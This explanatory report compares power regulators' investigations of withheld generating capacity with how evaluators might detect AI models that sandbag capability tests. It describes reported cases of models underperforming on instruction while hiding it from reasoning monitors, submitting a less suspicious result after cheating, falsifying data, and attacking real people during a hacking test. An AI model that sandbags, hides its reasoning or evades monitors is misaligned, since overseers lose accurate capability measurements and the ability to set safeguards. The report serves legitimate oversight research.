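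A model that did have to decide to underperform might reveal the decision in its written reasoning. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 sandbagging answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, which had been given a reason to underperform in their prompts but had not been trained to do so. In every case, the model's written reasoning contained some trace of the sandbagging, so an evaluator who could read it would have had a good chance of catching them. But both models are old, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that newer ones can do more without writing their reasoning down.

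It is also unclear whether trained models know they are hiding anything. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it may have come to believe the claim or only learned to produce the words. They surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a probe finds no deception in such a model, the probe may be faulty, or there may have been none. The same doubt applies to Oak.

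Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this by training models whose written reasoning showed that they knew the truth. One did badly on maths questions in English but normally in any other language. But checking a model's beliefs is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can verify only models that reveal their beliefs somewhere. A model that never revealed them would be the most important one to test a detector on, but researchers could not confirm that they had built it.

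Training-based methods may also look better in these experiments than they would in practice. Taylor and colleagues think password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that has its own reasons to hide its ability and might adapt to the evaluator's attempts. They suggest using synthetic documents to give future model organisms a reason to sandbag, and letting the models work out how. The experiment with Kimi K2.6 in *Propensities Please* did this only in part, because the model was also following an instruction to conceal its goal.

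## Investigations of suspected withholding by power companies

Researchers who train a model to hide an ability know the right answer when they test a detector on it. An energy regulator investigating a real power station doesn't, so it has to decide how much evidence is enough. Regulators drop most suspicions long before they have that much evidence.

### How few suspicions become cases

In the year to September 2025, FERC's analysts carried out 1,920 reviews of possible misconduct in electricity markets, according to FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement*. These led to 36 closer inquiries. The analysts referred 10 of them to FERC's investigators, or about one for every 190 reviews. They closed 21 and were still working on five when the year ended. The figures cover every kind of suspected misconduct, so they can't show how often an alarm about withholding is false.

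Investigators also receive cases from market monitors, whistleblowers and companies that report themselves. After gathering the facts, they send their preliminary findings to the company, which can respond with more evidence or another explanation. If they still believe the company committed a violation that deserves a penalty, they usually try to settle. FERC can also order a company to show why it should not pay a penalty.

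In the same year, investigators opened 24 cases of all kinds and closed 17 without action. They close a case if they find no violation, can't prove one, or think it doesn't deserve a penalty, so a closed case doesn't mean the company behaved properly.

### Germany's price peaks in 2024

Germans call a long spell with little sun or wind a *Dunkelflaute*. Two such spells, in November and December 2024, pushed the price of electricity as high as €936 per MWh, compared with a yearly average of about €79. Bundeskartellamt and Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of the investigation into price peaks in short-term electricity trading* (2025) reports 35 hours in those two months when the price was above €300, 34 of them on five days. Some prices were far above the running costs of even very expensive stations, and people began to ask whether companies had withheld capacity.

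The Bundeskartellamt, the competition authority, examined five large generating companies: EnBW, LEAG, RWE, Uniper and Vattenfall. It checked whether they had used all the capacity they reported as available, and whether the capacity they reported as unavailable really was unavailable.

The authority answered the first question by collecting operating schedules for stations above 10 MW. It did not need precise cost estimates, because nearly every station would have made a profit by running at such high prices. Almost all the available capacity had run. The five companies together left an average of about 170 MW unused between 5 pm and 7 pm on 6 November, and about 410 MW between 4 pm and 6 pm on 12 December.

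Most of this was storage, or flexible stations with very high running costs. Their owners pay more attention to the intraday market, where companies trade electricity on the day of delivery, than to the auction held the day before. On the afternoon of 12 December, the intraday price was well below the auction price, so a station that looked profitable at the auction price might have lost money by running. One company also said it had mistakenly reported some capacity as available.

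The second question was harder. If a company said it had reserved capacity to balance the grid, the authority compared the claim with the results of the auctions for balancing capacity. Owners of stations that also supply heat said the need for heat limited how they could run them. The authority asked several smaller companies how they could use similar stations, and compared the answers with what the large companies had reported. This comparison was sensible because a small company has little power to raise the price by withholding, and so has less reason to invent limits. The authority also checked start-up times and minimum running times.

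It found no evidence of a false report. But it acknowledged that an investigator cannot establish "with absolute certainty" that every station reported as unavailable really was, because the mix of technical and economic reasons differs from station to station. Its answer to the first question is therefore much stronger than its answer to the second. An owner that invented an ordinary fault at a station where such faults are common might have passed every check.

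### Why the early estimates of idle capacity were too high

Press reports after the price peaks suggested that far more capacity had stood idle. Germany had about 105.5 gigawatts (GW) of stations that could run regardless of the weather, and public data showed much less electricity reaching the grid. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy networks and polices market manipulation, found several mistakes in this comparison.

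- Stations were also supplying 11 to 12 GW to factories, railways and local grids, which the early estimates left out.
- Biomass, hydropower and various smaller types of station have a combined capacity of about 29 GW on paper, but the market has never used more than about 18 GW of it. A river may not carry enough water, for example.
- The public website that reports European generation had understated how much electricity German stations were feeding into the main grid.

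After correcting for these mistakes, the Bundesnetzagentur estimated that about 4.5 GW of available capacity was unused between 5 pm and 6 pm on 6 November, and 3.4 GW in the same hour on 12 December. Each of the first two mistakes was around 11 GW, more than twice the idle capacity that remained.

These estimates are also far above the Bundeskartellamt's 170 and 410 MW, but the two authorities measured different things. The Bundeskartellamt added up the schedules of five companies. The Bundesnetzagentur started with the whole country's capacity and subtracted everything it knew to be in use or unavailable, so any limit it didn't know about would look like idle capacity. For example, some heat-producing stations can't reach full output unless somebody needs the heat, and parts of November were mild. The estimates could also be too low, because the Bundesnetzagentur had no quarter-hourly data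 for some of the quantities it subtracted.

The Bundesnetzagentur also examined companies' offers and concluded that some companies had probably asked for more than their marginal costs. It did not regard this as a breach, since owners are supposed to recover part of their investment during shortages. To find manipulation, it would need evidence that a company had taken specific steps to create an artificial price. The Bundesnetzagentur (2025) said it had found no such evidence so far but was still examining some matters.

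### How this fits with the statistical evidence

Xu and colleagues' finding that German companies systematically withheld capacity could be right even if the inquiry was too, though the two seem to conflict, because the regression covered six years and the inquiry covered five days. If a company was slightly more likely to leave a unit off when doing so was profitable, the pattern could be clear over hundreds of thousands of observations but not visible in a week.

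The five days were also unusual because the price was €936. If the station cost €136 to run, its owner would have given up a margin of €800 on each megawatt withheld. Even a company with 4,900 MW of unsold output would have gained from withholding a megawatt only if that raised the price by more than €0.16, four times the slope in Xu and colleagues' steep-supply examples. The supply curve may have been that steep during the shortage, but the high price alone did not make withholding profitable.

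The standard of proof differed as well. The regression could not settle any individual case, whereas the Bundeskartellamt needed to show that a particular company held a dominant position and had left working, profitable capacity unused. Its inquiry is good evidence against large-scale withholding of available capacity on those five days, but it provides little evidence about the thousands of ordinary hours in which a company might have kept one marginal unit off.

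### InterGen: contracts that contradicted a notice

InterGen, a British power company, made false statements about its stations and admitted market manipulation. The *Final Notice Regarding the Imposition of a Financial Penalty* (2020) from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, describes what InterGen's traders did on four days in the autumn of 2016.

Between 7:00 and 11:30 am, the traders usually told the grid operator that one or more stations would shut down at noon and stay off for the rest of the day. The operator needed them for the evening peak, from about 5 pm to 7 pm, so it paid at least one station to keep running at its minimum level through the afternoon. After securing this payment, the traders announced that the stations would run during the peak after all. Several times they also overstated a station's minimum level, without any technical reason, so that the operator had to buy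 more.

The traders called the first step "pulling the PN", after the physical notification, which gives the operator a station's expected output. The tactic was familiar enough to have a name, but InterGen's contracts were probably more important evidence. InterGen had already sold electricity for the evening peak, so if its stations were really going to be off, it would have had to buy that electricity from someone else. It had bought some during the day, but none to cover the peak, and prices were so high that its staff knew, or ought to have known, that they could not buy enough. InterGen therefore could not honestly have expected its stations to produce nothing at the peak.

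InterGen agreed to repay £12.8 million and pay a penalty of £24.5 million. Ofgem had reduced the penalty by £10.5 million (30%) because InterGen admitted the breach and settled early. The reduction gave the company a financial incentive to admit the breach, but the contracts and notices would have been strong evidence without an admission.

NS Energy's *Ofgem found InterGen’s behaviour breached the Grid Code* reports that Ofgem opened its investigation in May 2017, after another company in the market noticed something suspicious. The case began with that company's suspicion rather than a statistical test. The final notice came nearly three years later.

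InterGen lied about what it intended to do, and its contracts showed its real intentions. A lie about a machine is harder to disprove, because the contracts could not have shown whether a pump had failed, for example.

### Berkshire: a true fact and a misleading explanation

The Berkshire station in Massachusetts cut its stated capacity to 150 MW on two days in January 2021. Its generator was working, and the pipeline company had restricted its gas. The owner left out only that it could have bought more expensive gas. According to Thompson Coburn, the station had already won a place in the day-ahead schedule for its full 251 MW in every hour of both days. The cut removed 101 MW that the grid operator, ISO-NE, was expecting. ISO-NE also gave the station a status meant for generators with design or environmental limits, although neither kind of limit was the reason it was producing less.

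The deciding evidence was that Tenaska Power Services, the firm handling the station's offers, had found replacement gas. An investigator who checked only the pipeline company's notice would have confirmed the owner's story. FERC's staff had to show that the station could have produced more and that its operator had been told otherwise, which did not require examining a turbine or calculating the effect on the market price.

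Tenaska agreed to repay $78,354 plus interest and pay a $51,000 penalty. It accepted the facts in the settlement but, according to FERC, neither admitted nor denied the violations. Such a settlement is weaker evidence than a finding against a company that contested the case, especially when a long defence could cost more than settling.

The same station was the subject of an earlier, different case. From 2008 to 2011, its owner and the company managing it concealed maintenance outages from ISO-NE, which believed the station was available. According to FERC (2016), a general manager told control-room staff that if ISO-NE ordered the station to run during one of these outages, they should acknowledge the order as if the station could start, then telephone the manager. The manager also helped prepare reports for the industry's outage database, and those reports omitted the outages too. Comparing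 two sets of records exposed Green Mountain Power's unreported outages, but the same check would have found no contradiction at Berkshire, because one person had influenced both sets.

### Terra-Gen: an email written in advance

Messages played a larger part in a Californian case that FERC settled in April 2026. Terra-Gen, a renewable energy company, was paid to charge its batteries from the grid when the operator needed to reduce the amount of electricity on the system. Charging was expensive when prices were high. McGuireWoods' *FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators’ Failure to Provide Value* reports that the company avoided charging at those times by claiming outages with no legitimate basis or disconnecting the batteries from the operator's automatic control.

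A Terra-Gen vice president had written in an email that if the operator called on the battery when prices were high, "we will leave the market". After the market monitor asked questions, the vice president told colleagues that "we did violate the tariff", meaning the market's rules. Terra-Gen left this out of a compliance report it sent to FERC's staff three months after the monitor's first contact.

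The first email is unusually good evidence because it gives the reason for the outages and was written before anybody needed an excuse. Without it, investigators would have had to argue from the timing, as the economists did in Sweden, and Terra-Gen could have replied that batteries break down more often under heavy use. The company paid a $4.95 million penalty and returned $681,007. It admitted breaking the market's rules and misleading FERC's staff, but neither admitted nor denied manipulation.

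### Salem Harbor: the start-up time that ended a case

FERC's case against Footprint Power failed because FERC staff had misjudged how a machine worked. Footprint bought the Salem Harbor power station in Massachusetts in 2012 and sold most of its stored oil back to the previous owner. Unit 4 was still obliged to provide 437 MW, for which Footprint received almost $4.4 million in June and July 2013. In July, ISO-NE's market monitor noticed that the unit was not reaching that output when ordered to run, and referred the case to FERC.

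Footprint allegedly did the reverse of withholding, by offering capacity that it lacked the fuel to provide. But as in withholding cases, the investigators had to work out what a station could have produced on days when it mostly wasn't running. FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2018) sets out their evidence, which included testimony from the company's chief operating officer and daily records of the oil in its tanks. Footprint replied that it had no economic motive, that it had acted in good faith and that environmental limits had restricted the unit. It also objected to the oil figures, but when the staff used the records Footprint preferred, their result hardly changed.

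The oil in the tanks was not the main problem. The staff had compared it with the amount Unit 4 would burn in 24 hours at full output, and found that it would run out between 1.8 and 5.2 hours early. But a cold unit needed 16 hours to reach its minimum output, using only 745 barrels of oil, and another 90 minutes to reach full output. If ISO-NE ordered it to start at 1 pm, it would reach full output at 6:30 the next morning. The most it could then run at that level before midnight was:

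24 − 6.5 = 17.5 hours

By the staff's own figures, there was enough oil for 18.8 to 22.2 hours, so the offers had been achievable. FERC's *Order Terminating Order to Show Cause Proceeding* (2019) records that the staff accepted this for 27 June to 17 July, which covered most of the alleged violations. They still believed that Footprint had broken the rules in the following week, but recommended dropping the whole case. FERC did so in February 2019, without ruling on who was right. It had proposed a penalty of $4.2 million and repayment of another $2 million.

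More than five years had passed since the monitor's referral. Footprint had not fully raised the start-up argument until August 2018, after FERC made the case public. ERRA's *Footprint Power, LLC Salem Harbor Facility* (2022), a set of training slides from an association of energy regulators, says FERC had never before withdrawn such an order. The slides present the withdrawal as proof that the process works. This is partly fair, since the staff changed their minds when they saw a better argument. But the start-up time was a basic feature of the unit, and an engineer asked to check the calculation in 2014 might have spotted the error.

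Measured output would have been safer evidence than a calculation. In a similar case against two AES companies in California, FERC's staff relied on output records showing that eight generating units repeatedly failed to reach their registered maximum between 2018 and 2020, so they did not have to predict how the units would have performed. FERC adds that other evidence suggested AES knew, or should have known, that some of the units could not reach that level. AES paid $6 million in total without admitting or denying the violations.

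### How much each rule requires an investigator to prove

Rules that require accurate information are the easiest to enforce, because an investigator has to show that a statement was wrong or misleading but may not need to show that this was intentional. Ofgem reports that the companies responsible for Carrington, a British power station, admitted inadvertently breaking the rules by giving the grid operator inaccurate operating data.

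Ofgem applied a stricter standard in its case against InterGen, which was whether the company's staff knew, or ought to have known, that their information was misleading. Under this standard, a company can't escape liability by making sure nobody asks awkward questions. To prove abuse of a dominant position under German law, the Bundeskartellamt has to show that the company was dominant in the market, that its capacity was available and that a sale would have covered its marginal cost.

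A regulator that can't prove abuse may therefore still be able to prove a false report. Terra-Gen admitted to false reporting but not to abuse. But a rule requiring accurate reports also catches honest mistakes, so the penalty has to depend on whether the error was deliberate.

AI regulators could use similar standards for developers. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a hacking test, although its own security team saw the model complete the same kind of task a week earlier. The regulator might be unable to prove that anyone arranged the failure, but under Ofgem's standard it could still argue that the developer ought to have known the report was misleading.

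### What an AI investigator would hold instead

An investigator looking into a suspiciously low score would have different records from those in the power cases, though several serve the same purpose.

| Evidence in the power cases | Closest equivalent for an AI model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and traders' phrases (Terra-Gen, InterGen) | Staff messages and training plans, or the model's written reasoning | A model may hold back without writing down why |
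| Contracts that contradicted a notice (InterGen) | The model's success at other work that needs the same ability | The other work may be easier than it looks |
| Replacement gas that the owner declined to buy (Berkshire) | Tools, time or training that the developer had but did not use | A developer can always have tried a little harder |
| Start-up time and fuel use (Salem Harbor) | Logs of the time and tools the model really had | The testing software may have recorded them wrongly |
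| Smaller companies' accounts of similar stations (Germany) | Other developers' results with the same testing software | Their models may use the software differently |

Investigators should check the logs first, because they could easily repeat a mistake like the one at Salem Harbor. A model might have 24 hours to complete a hacking task, for example, but lose 6.5 of them while the software sets up the computers. An investigator who compared its score with that of an earlier model that had worked for the full 24 hours could mistake the effect of the lost time for sandbagging. The investigator should send the developer the whole calculation, not just the conclusion, so that an engineer can find the error in days instead of years.

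An AI investigator could also repeat the event by giving a saved copy of the model the same test with more time, different tools or a different statement about the consequences. An energy regulator cannot rerun the morning of 31 October 2016 on the British grid to see what InterGen would have done without the prospect of a payment. Repeating a test works only if the developer has kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and the software around it. FERC's staff ordered Terra-Gen to preserve its records after the market monitor referred the case. An AI regulator would need to issue such an order as soon as a score looked suspicious, because the developer might otherwise replace the model within weeks.

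Messages are less useful as evidence when a model is suspected of sandbagging. An executive who writes "we will leave the market" understands the plan and has the authority to carry it out. A model's written reasoning may describe its decision accurately, omit it, or give a reason that played no part in it. Investigators should therefore treat an incriminating passage as a lead, and test it by changing the factor it cites and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

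Such a lead can still change the odds a great deal. In the earlier invented example, the conduct test flagged 18 sandbagging models and 24 honest ones. Suppose investigators read the reasoning of all 42 and find a suspicious passage for 60% of the sandbagging models and 5% of the honest ones, regardless of how far their scores fell short. That would be about 11 sandbagging models and one honest one. A model with both a failed test and a suspicious passage would then be sandbagging about nine times out of ten, which may justify an accusation if repeating the test gives the same result.

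About seven of the other 30 models would be sandbagging. A clean record would have lowered the probability that a model was sandbagging from 43% to 24%, much as the Bundeskartellamt's checks made false outages less likely without ruling them out. An evaluator could reasonably decline to accuse any of those 30 models of sandbagging and still keep strong safeguards on all of them until further elicitation had established what they could do.

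## What is reported about current AI models

A model's written reasoning can give an investigator a lead only if the model writes something revealing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report that OpenAI released with the model in September 2026, presents evidence that GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, could avoid writing anything revealing. It describes tests in which researchers told the model to sandbag and then tried to catch it. Results may differ for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version released in November.

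### Telling GPT-6 Astra to fail

The researchers tested the model on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, from a test called WMDP, and on 50 programming tasks. They gave it each item three times under each of four prompts: an ordinary one, one that told it to sandbag, one that added that a monitor would read its reasoning, and one that told it to avoid detection. An automated monitor then searched the reasoning for signs of sandbagging, without seeing the instruction.

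When told to sandbag, Astra lowered its WMDP score from 84.8% to 68.9%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also lowered its score. OpenAI counted a mistake as deliberate if the model answered the question correctly under the ordinary prompt but incorrectly when told to sandbag, then measured how many of these mistakes the monitor caught. When the prompt also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. It caught none of Astra's on the programming tasks. Sol did not sandbag on those tasks even when told to.

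OpenAI also tested the first stage of the monitoring system it uses on its own models. The system has access to answers and actions as well as reasoning. The first stage caught almost none of the wrong WMDP answers from either model under any prompt, which is not surprising, since a wrong quiz answer does no visible harm. On the programming tasks, it caught fewer than half of Astra's deliberate failures, and only 2.1% when the model tried to hide them. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

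An evaluator might still learn something by pooling the questions, as Ontario's grid operator pools stations. A fall of 15.9 points is about 64 of the 400 questions. If the monitor caught one in ten of those and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, it would flag about ten answers from the sandbagging model and four from an honest one. If it wrongly flagged 5%, the totals would be about 23 and 20, and the evaluator could hardly tell the two models apart. Pooling would not help on the programming tasks, where the monitor that read the reasoning caught nothing.

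Researchers had told Astra to sandbag, so these results show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the same point. Telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, without telling it to hide anything, made little difference to how often the monitor caught it sandbagging. But in a separate test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy computer system. When given the same kind of warning there, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and a monitor that had caught every successful attack from the reasoning alone missed many of them.

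Astra could not hide its work when OpenAI gave it difficult maths problems to solve secretly while it did other work. OpenAI chose problems that Astra could solve only by writing out its reasoning, and a monitor with access to everything the model wrote and did always noticed. Sandbagging may have been easier to conceal because choosing a wrong answer takes far less thought. A more elaborate plan, such as keeping scores just below several different thresholds, might require reasoning that a monitor could catch.

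However, models are becoming able to do more thinking without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Astra could solve maths problems about 31 minutes long without written reasoning, compared with about four minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether the model could evade monitors.

### Counting refusals as successes

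OpenAI already accounts for one reason a model may score below its ability. It trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a refusal lowers the score on a biology test even if the model knows the answer. OpenAI therefore also calculates each score with every refusal counted as a success.

| Biology test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
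|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The correction moves only the third result across its threshold, by adding 16 of that test's 60 questions to the score. This works like an impact test, because it puts the refusals back into the score to see whether the conclusion changes. OpenAI applied its "High" biology safeguards to Astra, so the refusals did not lead to weaker ones. But the method depends on recognising refusals. If Astra had deliberately chosen 16 wrong answers instead, OpenAI would have had no reason to add those questions back.

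By the same reasoning, a hidden ability would matter most in areas where a model is rated below the highest level. OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical", its highest level, for hacking, so there was no stricter level for the model to avoid by underperforming. It was rated below Critical in biology and below High in the ability to improve AI systems, so deliberately underperforming in either area could have affected the safeguards.

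### A possible case at Anthropic

A model may also have sandbagged without being told to. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found one apparent case. The model had found a way to cheat on a task and, after considering its options, submitted a less suspicious result. It said it did this to avoid suspicion of cheating, and it did not seem to be trying to look less capable.

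Avoiding suspicion is a benefit, so the case arguably meets van der Weij and colleagues' definition of sandbagging. It still differs from underperforming to escape restrictions, which evaluators of dangerous abilities fear most. One case is also weak evidence of how often this happens, particularly as Anthropic could recognise it only because the model wrote down its reason.

### How often models suspect a test

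AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Other measurements of evaluation awareness are lower, but they count different things.

| Model | Who measured it | What counted as awareness | Share of cases |
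|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (pre-release) | AISI | Considering that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Internal signs that it saw a test and let this affect a choice | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Apollo Research | Expressing awareness of a test in its reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Signs of awareness in its reasoning during replays of real coding tasks | 9.6% |

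OpenAI's figure is lower, probably because its staff had originally given the tasks to models as ordinary work. Even so, Sol showed awareness in only 2.8% of the same replays, and the models that did the original work showed it in 0.76%. Realistic tasks therefore seem to reduce awareness without removing it.

A model needs some suspicion that it is being tested to sandbag selectively, but it can have that suspicion and still do its best. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and evaluators read one transcript from each model and flag those that considered they might be in a test. If all 20 sandbagging models and 96% of the 980 honest ones considered this, the evaluators would flag 961 models. About 2% of those would be sandbagging, almost the same proportion as among all 1,000.

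The word "considered" also covers a wide range of beliefs, since a model might mention that it could be in a test and dismiss the idea, or be nearly certain of it. Measuring awareness hardly matters for many tests of dangerous abilities, because a list of multiple-choice questions about viruses is hard to mistake for anything but a test.

A model can also be wrong when it suspects that a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that recreated the incident. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. A model's statement that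 it is in a test is therefore poor evidence of what it would do outside one.

### Measuring what awareness changes

For sandbagging, the more useful figure is how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving this out of the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has an investigator review each transcript using tools for examining the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal activity connects awareness of being tested to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, did so in 36%. But according to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

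OpenAI partly checked whether awareness of being tested explained why Astra behaved better than Sol. In replayed coding tasks, Astra's more serious misbehaviour was 53% less frequent than Sol's. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model had written about being tested, the difference was about 57%, so written awareness did not explain the improvement. The check did not cover awareness that the models left unwritten, and it measured misbehaviour rather than hidden ability. To check for sandbagging, an evaluator could make some versions of a capability test look like ordinary work and see whether the model scored higher on them.

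OpenAI released Astra despite the sandbagging results because its alignment tests suggested that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. Apollo Research's results also favoured Astra, which falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. If Apollo is right, OpenAI's main reason for not worrying about covert sandbagging is weaker than it seems.

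### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of "diffuse sandbagging", which seems to mean slight underperformance spread over a lot of work. The limitations it lists include the possibility that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes. In a later system card, Anthropic said it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in hacking tests.

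METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the report on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mostly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

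The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could check whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but they could not look for evidence that Anthropic had missed or left out. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

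This matters for sandbagging because judging a model safe mainly because its capabilities are limited requires measuring those capabilities correctly. If a model had hidden an ability from Anthropic's tests, the internal report would have contained the low score, and the reviewers would have had no separate result to compare it with. However, Anthropic's staff use its models every day, which makes a large hidden ability less likely, at least for ordinary tasks.

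Anthropic gave METR much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It shared a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Although METR did not accuse any model of sandbagging, the disagreement shows why an outsider needs to examine the evidence behind a developer's decision that a model is below a threshold.

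### Who sees the evidence

A power-market monitor gets most of its evidence without having to negotiate for it. Owners have to send their offers and outage reports to the grid operator and supply many of the cost figures the monitor uses, and meters record what each station produces. The monitor receives these records continuously for every company in the market, and it does not work for the companies it watches.

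An AI developer holds the closest equivalents to the evidence used to detect withheld power-station capacity, including the model's weights, logs of the model's work and records of failed test runs. Outsiders other than regulators with legal powers see only what the developer agrees to show them.

| Who is checking | What they can examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Power-market monitor | Offers, outage reports and measured output from every station | Market rules require owners to report, all year round |
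| Apollo Research, on GPT-6 Astra | A near-final version of the model, with readable reasoning for part of the time | Three days of testing |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
| METR, November | A private risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

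The November terms were better, but readers still could not check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, and METR described what was missing, but the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence it cannot see.

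Outside evaluators are getting more continuous access to AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its first assessment of several companies together, covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees. Such a team could see failed runs and ask the engineers about them, so it might learn more about a model than a market monitor usually learns about a power station's pump.

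The main difference is that Anthropic gives this access voluntarily. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, too few staff, and close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses such ties, and it shares a building with some AI companies' staff. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but this addresses only part of the objection. After Gyges wrote, METR publicly disagreed about the early-warning threshold, which suggests that it can reach unwelcome conclusions. But a market monitor can reach such conclusions without risking its access to future data.

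Even with complete access, investigators would have an enormous number of transcripts to read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents. Anthropic discovered only later, while assembling records for METR, that the search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

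Those searches were for contact with real systems, which leaves traces such as web addresses, whereas a deliberately wrong answer may leave no trace in the log. An evaluator searching for sandbagging would also need the model's results on comparable tasks, and would have to decide how far to trust one version of Claude to review another's work.
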